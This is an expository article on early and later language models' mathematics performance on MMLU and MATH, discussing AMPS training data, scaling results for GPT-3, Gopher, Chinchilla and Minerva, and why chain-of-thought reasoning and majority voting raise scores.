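Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that models would need practice in basic mathematics before they could learn from competition problems, so they also released a much larger collection, Auxiliary Mathematics Problems and Solutions (AMPS). It takes up 23 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes of text used to pretrain Google's BERT.

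Over 100,000 of its problems come from Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons. They cover 693 types of exercise, from simple addition to Stokes' theorem in multivariable calculus, and all have worked solutions. In one problem, a history class of 60 has girls and boys in the ratio 9 to 6, and the solver must find the number of boys. Six of every 15 students are boys, so the class has 24 boys.

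The researchers generated about five million more problems with 100 scripts in Mathematica, a commercial program for algebra and calculus. Each script produced around 50,000 exercises on a topic such as eigenvalues or conic sections, but only 37 scripts also produced solutions. AMPS is more varied than DeepMind Mathematics, which has only a few dozen types of exercise and leaves out geometry and logarithms.

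During training, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the Khan Academy problems five times their natural weight and halved the weight of the generated problems, which would otherwise have dominated. The smaller models in the first MATH trials, including versions of GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, were trained on AMPS. GPT-3, the largest model in those trials, was not, because OpenAI's service did not allow outsiders to train it on so much data.

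## What the first models got wrong in logic, algebra and school mathematics

The first language models tested on MMLU did worst in mathematics and logic, where some of their scores were no better than guessing. On MATH, they failed more than nine in ten problems. These results date from 2020 to 2022, and current models do far better. The results show how much mathematics the early models learned from ordinary text, and that making the models larger did little by itself to improve their mathematics.

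### GPT-3's scores by subject

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes on MMLU. The three smaller models, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would produce. The full model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%. It got 50.4% in the social sciences and 40.8% in the humanities, but only 36.7% in STEM. Without the five solved examples in the prompt, it still scored about 37.7% overall, keeping two-thirds of its lead over guessing.

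GPT-3's best subject was US foreign policy, at 69%, and its worst was college chemistry, at 26%. Nine of its ten worst subjects were mathematical or heavy on calculation. According to the GPT-3 scores listed in *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first LLaMA models, those nine include formal logic, and the exception is moral scenarios, in which the model has to decide whether someone is doing something clearly wrong.

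The list gives GPT-3 scores of 30.0% in abstract algebra, 29.0% in formal logic and 28.0% in high-school mathematics, all probably rounded. For college mathematics it gives 34.5%, which is impossible on a test of 100 questions. The MMLU paper gives 35.0%.

None of the three scores is clearly better than guessing. Someone who guesses on all 100 abstract algebra questions gets 25 right on average, with a standard error of 4.3, so 30 right answers are unremarkable. The other two scores are also only about one standard error above 25%. Across all seven quantitative subjects, however, GPT-3 answered about 30% of the 1,304 questions correctly, which is four standard errors above guessing. Corrected for guessing, that score is about 7%, so GPT-3 had some ability in these subjects, but not much.

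GPT-3's unfamiliarity with exam questions doesn't seem to explain why STEM came last. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 fine-tuned on other question-and-answer datasets. This training clearly helped, as UnifiedQA scored 48.9% on MMLU with 11 billion parameters, a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. But its scores were just as uneven, with 56.6% in the social sciences and 40.2% in STEM.

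### Three questions and the steps they need

An abstract algebra question in the MMLU paper asks for which values of *c* the system ℤ₃[*x*]/(*x*² + *c*) is a field. The options are 0, 1, 2 and 3. ℤ₃ is arithmetic with only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, where 3 counts as 0, 4 counts as 1, and so on. A field is a number system that allows division by anything except zero. A standard theorem states that this particular system is a field exactly when *x*² + *c* is never zero for *x* = 0, 1 or 2. That leaves three small checks:

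- If *c* = 0, then *x* = 0 gives zero.
- If *c* = 1, the three values of *x* give 1, 2 and 2, so nothing gives zero.
- If *c* = 2, then *x* = 1 gives 3, which counts as zero.

The answer is 1. Nearly all the difficulty is in recalling the theorem. A solver needs it to calculate anything, and can then finish in a few seconds.

A formal logic question gives two statements, *E* ⊃ (*F* · *E*) and ~*E* · *F*. The first means "if *E*, then both *F* and *E*", and the second means "not *E*, but *F*". The solver has to decide whether they are equivalent, contradictory, merely consistent, or inconsistent. The usual method is to list every combination of true and false for *E* and *F*.

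| *E* | *F* | *E* ⊃ (*F* · *E*) | ~*E* · *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | false |

The two statements agree in some rows and disagree in others, so they are neither equivalent nor contradictory. Both are true in the third row, so they are consistent, which is option C. Anyone who has taken a logic course knows the method, but carrying it out means filling in eight values and then comparing them. GPT-3 had to do the equivalent of this while computing a single token. Errors in the answer key may also account for some of the marks it lost in formal logic.

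One high-school mathematics question asks for the sum *i* + *i*² + *i*³ + … + *i*²⁵⁹, where *i* is the square root of −1. Adding 259 terms one by one would take too long in an exam, but the powers of *i* repeat in a cycle of four (*i*, −1, −*i* and 1) that adds up to zero. The first 256 terms make 64 full cycles, so the sum is just the last three terms, *i* − 1 − *i* = −1. The question depends on choosing a method, because little computation remains once the solver has noticed the cycle.

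MMLU grades only the final answer letter, so the subject scores can't show whether GPT-3 didn't know the theorem, chose a bad method or made a mistake applying a good one.

### Facts and procedures

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that this pattern arose because GPT-3 acquired declarative knowledge (knowing that something is so) more readily than procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). Their example is the order of operations in arithmetic, which American pupils remember by the acronym PEMDAS. Given the start of a sentence about PEMDAS, GPT-3 correctly continued it with "Parentheses Exponents Multiplication Division Addition Subtraction". But given "(1 + 1) × 2 =", it wrote 3. The right answer is 4; ignoring the parentheses and multiplying first gives 3.

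The idea is plausible given how pretraining works. Many web pages state the PEMDAS rule in almost the same words, so a model can learn to repeat it. To learn to apply the rule to any expression, a model needs many worked calculations, and mathematics is a small part of online text.

Still, the evidence for this explanation is thin, and Hendrycks and colleagues call it speculation. The two prompts illustrate it but are too few to test it. GPT-3 also did badly in professional law and moral scenarios, which need no arithmetic, although applying a legal rule to an unfamiliar case is arguably a procedure too. Some of its most confident mistakes were about plain facts. When asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, it chose 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence instead of the correct answer, 46.

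A separate test in the MATH paper suggests that the explanation is too simple. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3 sequences from the C-Test, on which people's scores correlate strongly with IQ. One asks for the next letter after a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The letters alternate between a, z, y, x, which runs backwards through the alphabet, and a, c, e, which skips every other letter, so the answer is g. GPT-3 did terribly on such sequences. When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, from 0 for a to 25 for z, its accuracy on the hardest ones rose to about 40%, compared with around 20% for average people.

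The rule behind each sequence was the same in both versions. So GPT-3 could sometimes work out and follow a rule it had not seen stated explicitly, but whether it did depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the problem. A failure on one format is poor evidence that a model lacks the procedure altogether. The same is true of a failure when answering directly, because the model may be able to solve the problem when it writes out its working.

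### Was college mathematics easier than elementary mathematics?

GPT-3 scored 47.4% in college medicine and 35.0% in college mathematics, but 29.9% in elementary mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues took these scores as a sign that the model learned subjects in a different order from the one teachers use.

The two mathematics scores are too close to support this. GPT-3's standard error was 4.77 points on the 100 college questions and 2.36 points on the 378 elementary ones. The standard error of the difference is therefore

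√(4.77² + 2.36²) ≈ 5.3 points,

and the actual difference is 5.1 points. A gap of about one standard error comes up often by chance, even when a model is equally good at both subjects. High-school mathematics, at 28.0%, doesn't help either. All three scores are so near 25% that it makes little sense to ask in which order GPT-3 had learned these subjects, since it had hardly learned any of them.

GPT-3 scored 17.5 points higher in college medicine than in elementary mathematics, a gap too large to attribute to chance. It is about four standard errors of the difference, and the college medicine score, based on 173 questions, has a standard error of 3.8 points. A person who can pass exams in college medicine would almost certainly know how to do elementary mathematics, so GPT-3 differs from human students here. But this is less strange than mastering calculus before multiplication would be,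 because the medicine questions cover topics such as introductory biochemistry and sociology, and a solver can answer many such questions from memory.

### Scores on MATH

On MATH, where the models had to produce the answer themselves, Hendrycks and colleagues measured scores from 3.0% to 6.9%. The GPT-2 models trained first on AMPS, the practice collection, and then on MATH's training problems. One GPT-3 model trained only on MATH's training problems. The others got no extra training but saw eight problems with their final answers in the prompt.

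| Model | Parameters | Preparation | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | AMPS and MATH training | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | AMPS and MATH training | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | AMPS and MATH training | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | AMPS and MATH training | 6.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | eight examples in the prompt | 3.0% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | MATH training | 5.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | eight examples in the prompt | 5.2% |

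The best model was less than a hundredth the size of the largest one, but practice on AMPS made up for the difference. The smallest GPT-2 model, with AMPS, did about as well as a GPT-3 model with 130 times as many parameters that had trained on the MATH problems alone. The paper gives two scores for that GPT-3 model, 5.6% in its table of results and 5.2% in the text, but the comparison holds with either, because the standard error on 5,000 problems is about 0.3 points. The two models are from different generations, though, so a 130-fold increase in size is a rough estimate of what AMPS was worth.

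Model size made a much smaller difference. Among the GPT-2 models, one with 15 times as many parameters as another scored 1.5 points higher. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve MATH. Later training methods made that forecast less important.

The largest GPT-2 model solved about 15% of the level-1 problems and 4% of the level-5 problems. Problems that are harder for people were also harder for the model, but it failed on most of the easy ones too. Its scores by subject did not follow the order in which students normally learn them. It got 8.8% in precalculus but only 6.2% in algebra.

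Even these low scores may overstate what the models could do. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, and a model trained on thousands of such answers can learn which ones are common. It will then sometimes guess correctly without solving the problem.

### Written solutions and hints

Hendrycks and colleagues trained GPT-2 to produce either only the answer or a complete solution, depending on the last words of the prompt. Half of the training examples showed only the answer, and the rest included the working. The scores in the table above are for answers without working. The researchers thought writing out the steps might help, since the model could spread its computation over many tokens and use its intermediate results.

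Writing out the steps before answering lowered the largest GPT-2 model's score on MATH from 6.9% to 5.3%, a drop of more than three standard errors. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that after writing a wrong step, the model continued as if it were correct, and the errors accumulated.

The sample solutions in the paper are fluent and mostly on topic, but they vary widely in quality. One problem asks how many three-digit numbers of the form *ab*5 are divisible by 3. A number is divisible by 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, so the two-digit number *ab* must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. GPT-2's solution gives this condition correctly, counts 90 two-digit numbers, a third of which meet it, and arrives at 30. The official solution is longer and reaches the same number by listing six cases.

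In another problem, Dora walks along a grid and picks one of four directions at random at each crossing. The question is how likely she is to walk exactly around a certain square in her first four steps. She can go around it clockwise or anticlockwise, and each route has a probability of (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, so the answer is 1/128. GPT-2 wrote that the probability was 5/10 = 1/2, without explaining where the 5 and the 10 came from.

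A third solution reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. The problem is to find the smallest value of (*a*² + *b*²)/(*a* − *b*) for positive numbers with *a* > *b* and *ab* = 8. Since *a*² + *b*² = (*a* − *b*)² + 16, the expression equals (*a* − *b*) + 16/(*a* − *b*), which is smallest when *a* − *b* = 4 and is then 8. GPT-2 introduced a new variable for *a* + *b*, wrote a series of inequalities that do not follow from one another, and ended with 8, which the grading program would count as correct.

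The researchers also trained and tested a GPT-2 model with 0.7 billion parameters on problems followed by part of the official solution as a hint. The model scored 6.4% with no hint and only about 40% with "99%" of the solution, meaning everything up to the final answer.

Perhaps the most striking result in the paper is that the model failed more than half the time even when it was given all of the solution before the final answer. Some solutions do leave a last calculation for the end. In the marbles problem, for example, the text before the answer gives one pair of yellow marbles and six mixed pairs, and the model would still have to add them. But a person who could follow the solution would rarely get this wrong. So the low scores on MATH came partly from failing to find clever methods and partly from the model often being unable to use a method it had been given.

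The largest GPT-2 model scored 6.9% when its training included written solutions and 6.3% when it didn't, giving only a final answer in both cases. The difference is about 1.2 standard errors if the two models' errors are unrelated, so it could easily be chance, though Hendrycks and colleagues present it as a benefit of the solutions.

### How confident the models were

A model that is often wrong would be more useful if its confidence showed when to distrust it. On MMLU, a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the letter it chooses. A well-calibrated model is right on about 60% of the questions it answers with 60% confidence.

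Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy in each subject. Without solved examples in the prompt, the two differed by up to 24 percentage points. With examples, the largest gap was 14 points, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects rose from 0.63 to 0.81. Elementary mathematics was one of the poorly calibrated subjects, with a root-mean-square calibration error of 19.4% without examples. This measure groups answers by confidence, compares each group's confidence with its accuracy, and gives extra weight to large gaps.

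On MATH, a model's confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were right. Hendrycks and colleagues defined confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer. For the largest GPT-2 model it was often close to 100%, although the model was right only 6.9% of the time. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Since the model gave more than 13 wrong answers for every right one, a user who kept only its most confident answers would probably still have kept mostly wrong ones.

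### What larger models gained

In December 2021, DeepMind presented Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) compared it with smaller models trained on the same collection of text for the same number of tokens, 300 billion. This comparison shows the effect of size more clearly than one with GPT-3, which was trained on different text.

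Chinchilla followed in March 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that models like Gopher were too large for the amount of text they had processed. Chinchilla used the same amount of computing for training as Gopher, but it had only 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In both papers, the models saw five solved examples and then answered MMLU questions directly. The table shows their results in the seven quantitative subjects. The combined row weights each subject by its number of questions.

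| Subject | GPT-3 (175 billion) | Small Gopher model (7.1 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | Chinchilla (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 29.9% | 26.2% | 33.6% | 41.5% |
| High-school mathematics | 28.0% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 31.9% |
| High-school statistics | 30.5% | 47.2% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Formal logic | 29.0% | 18.3% | 35.7% | 33.3% |
| Econometrics | 33.0% | 25.4% | 43.0% | 38.6% |
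| Abstract algebra | 30.0% | 28.0% | 25.0% | 31.0% |
| College mathematics | 35.0% | 25.0% | 37.0% | 32.0% |
| *Seven subjects combined* | about 30% | about 28% | about 35% | about 40% |
| *All of MMLU* | 43.9% | 29.5% | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Between GPT-3 and Chinchilla, the overall score rose by 24 points, but the combined score in the quantitative subjects rose by only about 10. The contrast is even clearer within the Gopher family, where going from 7.1 to 280 billion parameters raised the score from 30.4% to 84.2% in world religions and from 27.4% to 83.3% in marketing. The score in abstract algebra fell from 28.0% to 25.0%, and the score in high-school mathematics hardly changed. Rae and colleagues found that Gopher outscored the smaller models in its family in all 57 subjects except these two. They doubted that size alone would produce breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical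 reasoning.

Gopher's good score in high-school statistics may be misleading. The small Gopher model got 47.2% in this subject, though it did barely better than guessing on MMLU as a whole. It is hard to believe that it could do statistics and almost nothing else. It may have kept choosing the same letter, and that letter may have been correct unusually often. If so, Gopher's 50.0% isn't much evidence of ability either. That matters because statistics accounts for about two-thirds of Gopher's gain over GPT-3 in the seven subjects. In the other six combined, Gopher scored about 32% and GPT-3 about 30%.

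Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, which were formal logic, college mathematics, econometrics and moral scenarios. In the three quantitative subjects, the losses were small: three questions out of 126 in formal logic, and five each in college mathematics and econometrics. Each loss is less than one standard error of the difference, so they don't show that Chinchilla was worse at these subjects. But they make it unlikely that Chinchilla improved on Gopher in these subjects by anywhere near the 18 points it gained in conceptual physics or the 19 in human sexuality. In elementary mathematics, its lead of eight points is more than two standard errors.

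The models may have made some of these mistakes because of how their software processed numbers and symbols. Rae and colleagues noticed that Gopher was worse than an earlier model at predicting text from DeepMind Mathematics, the set of generated school exercises, and suggested that its tokens represented numbers poorly. Gopher's software also standardised unusual characters before splitting text into tokens, so a superscript ² became an ordinary 2. Hoffmann and colleagues dropped this step for Chinchilla and thought the change helped particularly with mathematics and chemistry. None of this would explain a low score on a question written in plain words, such as the one about the blinking lights.

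Overall progress on MMLU was faster than forecasters had expected. In a 2021 forecasting competition, 73 participants predicted on average that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Gopher passed the first figure half a year early, and Chinchilla passed the second more than a year early. But scores in abstract algebra were still close to guessing, which the overall score didn't show. They remained low into early 2023, when Meta's LLaMA models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters scored 29%, 34%, 32% and 34% in that subject, according to *LLaMA*.

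Models' calibration improved more than their performance in algebra. Rae and colleagues report that Gopher's confidence matched its accuracy well across MMLU's subjects. A well-calibrated model can still do poorly in mathematics, because a model that gives each option a probability of 25% and is right a quarter of the time is perfectly calibrated.

### PaLM and the gap between the two tests

Google's 2022 model PaLM had up to 540 billion parameters. Lewkowycz and colleagues report its results on MATH and MMLU's STEM questions as a baseline for their own model, Minerva.

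| Model | MMLU, STEM subjects | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 22.0% | 1.5% |
| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 39.1% | 4.4% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 58.7% | 8.8% |

The largest model correctly answered 58.7% of the STEM questions but fewer than one in eleven MATH problems. Correcting for guessing lowers the STEM score to about 45%, which narrows the gap only a little. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the tests' content, since most of the STEM questions are not mathematical and a good memory helps a lot with them.

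PaLM was 360 times as large as GPT-2 and scored 1.9 points higher, at 8.8% against 6.9%, but the two models worked under different conditions. PaLM had no special training on MATH, but its prompt included four solved problems and it wrote out its working. GPT-2 had trained on millions of exercises and gave only final answers. The 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored lower than even the smallest GPT-2 model, which had about an eightieth as many parameters but had trained on the exercises.

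## Why writing out the steps raises scores

Sprague, Yin and colleagues found in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 35.2% of MATH problems when it had to answer immediately and 73.3% when it wrote out its working first. (CoT is short for chain of thought.) For GPT-2, writing out the working had slightly lowered the score. So the steps can help a lot, but only if the model has learned to write useful ones.

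### Computation per token

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a fixed stack of layers. They generate each new token with one pass through the stack. Within a layer, the model can do many small calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The version of Google's Minerva with 62 billion parameters has 64 layers. When it answers directly, it has to work out the first token of the answer within those 64 layers, whether the question is 7 × 8 or an olympiad problem.

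A chain of thought loosens this limit, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A result that took all 64 layers to reach is then available to the first layer in the next pass. A 100-token solution can involve up to 6,400 layers in sequence. The text also stores intermediate results, so the model doesn't have to calculate them again.

One algebra problem in MATH asks where a line crosses the *y*-axis, given that it is parallel to *y* = 4*x* + 6 and passes through the point (5, 10). Lewkowycz and colleagues print Minerva's solution, which goes like this in outline:

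- The line has the same slope as the given one, so *y* − 10 = 4(*x* − 5).
- *y* − 10 = 4*x* − 20
- *y* = 4*x* − 10
- At *x* = 0, *y* = 4 · 0 − 10 = −10.

Each line needs only a small operation on the line before it. To get the third line, the model adds 10 to both sides, copying the 4*x* and using the −20 without working out 4 × 5 again. If the model answered directly, its first token would probably be the minus sign, so it would need to find the slope, multiply 4 by 5 and compare the result with 10 before writing anything. A good model may manage that here, but longer problems soon need more dependent steps than it can complete before it starts writing.

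Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that the limit affects some quite basic mathematics. One of their tasks is to solve *m* linear equations with *m* unknowns, using arithmetic with remainders like that in the abstract algebra question from MMLU. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its width grows no faster than some polynomial in *m*, it cannot give the solution directly for large enough *m*. But a transformer with four layers and a width that doesn't depend on *m* can write out a solution that eliminates one unknown at a time. The negative result assumes that two classes of problems in complexity theory, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

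*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a very short chain of thought hardly extends what a transformer can compute, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds clear new abilities. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports matching experiments. On tasks that seem to require one step after another, transformers without a chain of thought needed a great many layers or failed altogether.

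These theorems describe what a transformer could do with the right parameters, which training may not find. They also concern problems that grow without limit. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that a related theorem would guarantee failure for a particular 7-billion-parameter model only if the prompt were longer than 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. A MATH problem has perhaps a hundred tokens, so only experiments can show whether this limitation matters for MATH.

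Kurtulush ran such an experiment on 800 MATH problems with Qwen-2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Kurtulush used the number of equations as a rough measure of how many steps a problem needs.

| Equations | Problems | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 336 | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 175 | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 52 | 15.4% | 82.7% |

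Direct answering got much worse as the number of equations rose, but answering with a chain of thought hardly did. This fits a limit on dependent steps better than it fits general difficulty, because harder problems should have hurt both methods. The last row has a standard error of about five points, but the trend is far larger. The experiment doesn't separate the two benefits of a chain of thought, stored results and extra computation, because Kurtulush allowed 2,048 tokens for written solutions and 64 for direct answers, which gave the model both.

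### Steps, dots and late explanations

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these benefits in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their method, which they named chain-of-thought prompting, makes a small change to few-shot prompting by including the working as well as the answer in the prompt's solved examples. In one of their illustrations, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples gave only the answers, the model answered 27. When they included the working, it correctly wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

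On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, writing out the steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. On one-step problems, it made little difference or slightly lowered scores.

Wei and colleagues then changed what the model wrote. In one version, it wrote a row of dots, as many as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. In another, it gave the answer before the reasoning. Both scored about the same as direct answering. Reasoning written after the answer can't affect it, so this version mainly tests whether worked examples help the model use relevant knowledge. Apparently, that alone isn't enough to raise scores. Writing dots gives the model extra passes through its layers, but the dots don't carry intermediate results back to the first layer.

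However, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, do help transformers trained to use them on certain problems whose parts can be worked on in parallel. Most of the algebra in MATH can't be split up this way, because each line usually depends on the one before.

Models' internal activity also provides some evidence. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) used probes, small programs that try to read a value from that activity, while models solved multi-step arithmetic problems. The probes became better at predicting each value a few tokens before it appeared in the text, so the models seem to have worked out the values as they went along. If the models had computed the answer before writing the steps, the probes should have found it earlier. These were artificial exercises, and models may process familiar competition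 problems differently.

Wei and colleagues found that only models with around 100 billion parameters benefited from writing out the steps. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. But size was probably a proxy for training. In tests by Sprague and colleagues two years later, writing out the steps raised the MATH score of a Qwen 2 model with only 7 billion parameters from 13.3% to 53.7%. Meta's older Llama 2 model, also with 7 billion parameters, went from 4.0% to 4.2%. Since the two models are the same size, the difference must come mostly from their training.

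### Minerva

Minerva, from June 2022, shows how much training on mathematical text can add to a model's scores. To build it, Lewkowycz and colleagues further trained Google's PaLM models on a new collection of 38.5 billion tokens. About 21 billion came from papers on the preprint server arXiv, and 17.5 billion came from web pages containing mathematics. Each source supplied 47.5% of the training mix, and the other 5% was general text from PaLM's pretraining data.

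The main novelty was that the formulas were intact. Programs that turn web pages into plain text often delete the code that displays formulas, leaving sentences like "the solutions are and". Lewkowycz and colleagues searched for pages whose code contained signs of mathematics and kept the formulas in LaTeX or a similar notation. They discarded formulas in another format, which affected about a fifth of the pages. The papers were already in LaTeX. The researchers kept 1.2 million of the 2 million papers, after removing unsuitable ones such as those with no section headings.

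They trained models in three sizes. The largest, with 540 billion parameters, processed only 26 billion tokens, which is less than one full pass through the new collection. The smallest made about four passes.

For MATH, every model received the same prompt, with four worked examples from the training problems. In one, Terrell lifts two 20-pound weights 12 times, and the question is how many times he must lift two 15-pound weights to lift the same total. The solution calculates the total, 2 × 12 × 20 = 480 pounds, then solves 30*n* = 480 to get *n* = 16. Minerva then wrote a solution to each new problem in up to 512 tokens, without a calculator.

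| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The rise from 8.8% to 33.6% between the first two columns came from a change in training. It is sometimes credited to chain of thought, but PaLM wrote out its steps too. Training had a much larger effect than size. The middle Minerva model scored three times as high as the largest PaLM model, with less than an eighth of the parameters.

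Fine-tuning on MATH's own training problems raised the smallest PaLM model's score from 1.5% to 5.6%. The same fine-tuning did not improve the smallest Minerva model, which scored 13.4% at best afterwards. Its 164 billion training tokens had presumably already taught it what it could learn from 7,500 more solutions. A small check with altered problems found little sign that Minerva was reproducing memorised answers.

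Minerva's extra training raised the largest model's score on MMLU's STEM questions from 58.7% to 63.9% when the model answered directly. The score rose to 75.0% when the model wrote out its reasoning 16 times for each question and the researchers took the most common answer. This 11-point gain combines the effects of written reasoning and voting. On Poland's national mathematics exam of May 2022, the largest model scored 65% and the middle-sized one scored 57%, which was the national average in 2021.

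### Majority voting

In majority voting, a model writes many solutions to the same problem, and the most common final answer counts as its answer. The solutions differ because the model picks each token partly at random instead of always taking the most probable one. Lewkowycz and colleagues used 64 solutions per problem for the largest Minerva model and 256 for the smaller ones.

Suppose a model has a 34% chance of solving a problem correctly with a single solution. If no wrong answer appears in more than 10% of its solutions, the correct answer will almost always win a vote among 64 solutions. But if one wrong answer appears in 40% of them, the correct answer will win only about a quarter of the time, assuming the solutions are independent. With 256 solutions, that falls to about one time in eight, because more votes make the model's most common answer more likely to win, even when it is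 wrong.

Voting works on MATH because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually only one right answer. Arithmetic slips tend to produce different numbers each time. A misreading is a bigger problem because it can lead many solutions to the same wrong answer. In the problem about Tom's marbles, a model that often treats the three yellow marbles as distinct will repeatedly get 15, and voting can't correct that.

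Most of the benefit comes early. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 solutions gave 97% of the accuracy they could get from a much larger number. For the middle Minerva model, the figures without SymPy's help in comparing answers were as follows:

| How the answer was chosen | MATH score |
|---|---|
| One solution, always the most probable token | 26.5% |
| One solution, tokens partly at random | 21.8% |
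| Many solutions, the one the model finds most probable | 23.8% |
| Many solutions, majority vote | 42.0% |

The random choices make each solution worse, but voting more than makes up for it. Picking the solution with the highest probability instead hardly helps, which fits the poor calibration of GPT-2's answers on MATH.

When the same model wrote 256 solutions to each problem, at least one had the right final answer for 84.5% of the problems. Some of these solutions reached the answer through bad reasoning, but Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the model still produced at least one correct solution for more than 68% of the problems. So the model could often produce a correct solution even when a wrong answer won the vote. Voting on 64 solutions also takes about 64 times as much computing as producing one. A score with voting and a score from a single attempt are therefore results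 of different tests, even when both are listed under the same model's name.

### Where a chain of thought helps

By 2024, many researchers were using chains of thought for every kind of question. To find out whether this was worthwhile, Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answering, giving 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points in tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories together, scores rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

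Published comparisons can be a biased sample, because researchers are more likely to write up a method that worked. Sprague and colleagues therefore also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. The models' average MATH score rose from about 22% with direct answering to 49% with a chain of thought. Their average MMLU score rose only from about 72% to 75%. Kurtulush found similar gains on MMLU, between 2.4 and 4.6 points, for three other models.

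Even the small gain on MMLU comes largely from mathematics. Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Questions with an equals sign were only about a tenth of the total, but they accounted for "as much as 95%" of the gain. The share was 94% for Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters, 58% for GPT-4o and 10% for Llama 2, with a median of about 62% across the 14 models. Although a tenth of the questions typically produced over half of the gain, written reasoning may still help with the rest.

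The gains in individual subjects were much larger than the gain in the overall score. The Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 46.8% in elementary mathematics when answering directly and 88.4% when using a chain of thought. In high-school mathematics, its score rose from 39.6% to 71.5%. GPT-3, answering directly, had scored below 30% in both. Written reasoning also helped with moral scenarios, another of GPT-3's worst subjects. Each of those questions requires judging two separate stories, so the model has to combine two results.

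### Planning and execution

Solving a word problem involves setting up the right calculation and then carrying it out. Sprague and colleagues called these stages planning and execution. The stages roughly match two of the five steps described earlier, choosing a method and carrying it out, except that planning also includes reading the problem.

One GSM8K problem says that Courtney counted 48 people, but that this overstates the true number by 20%. A plan for it could be a line of Python code, `people = 48 / 1.2`, and executing the plan gives 40. To find out where a chain of thought helps, Sprague and colleagues had models write such a plan first and then finished the problem in three ways:

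- The model gave the answer directly from its plan.
- The model worked through its plan step by step in writing.
- An external solver, which is an ordinary program outside the model, ran the plan. For mathematics, this was the Python interpreter.

The table compares these with direct answering and an ordinary chain of thought for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K and GSM8K-Hard. GSM8K-Hard has the same problems as GSM8K but with larger numbers.

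| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 39.1% | 12.8% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2% | 15.8% |
| Chain of thought | 96.1% | 47.8% |
| Plan, then chain of thought | 94.7% | 49.7% |
| Plan, then external solver | 94.4% | 68.0% |

Having a plan raised the score by only three points on either set, while writing out the steps raised it by more than 30. The plans must mostly have been good, because the Python interpreter got 94.4% of the GSM8K answers right from plans of this kind. So the model usually planned the right calculation but failed to do it in one go. Even written steps weren't reliable with larger numbers, where the solver beat a chain of thought by 18 to 26 points for all four models compared. Minerva had a similar weakness two years earlier. Its largest version got over 80% of 10-digit additions right, but only a little over 20% of 18-digit ones.

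Sprague and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that a chain of thought is a "poor (but universal)" approximation to a solver. On ordinary GSM8K, the solver beat a chain of thought for only one of the four models. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in everyday English, it did worse for all four, mainly because the solver could not parse between 17% and 47% of what the models wrote. Models can often follow a plan that isn't in the exact format a solver needs.

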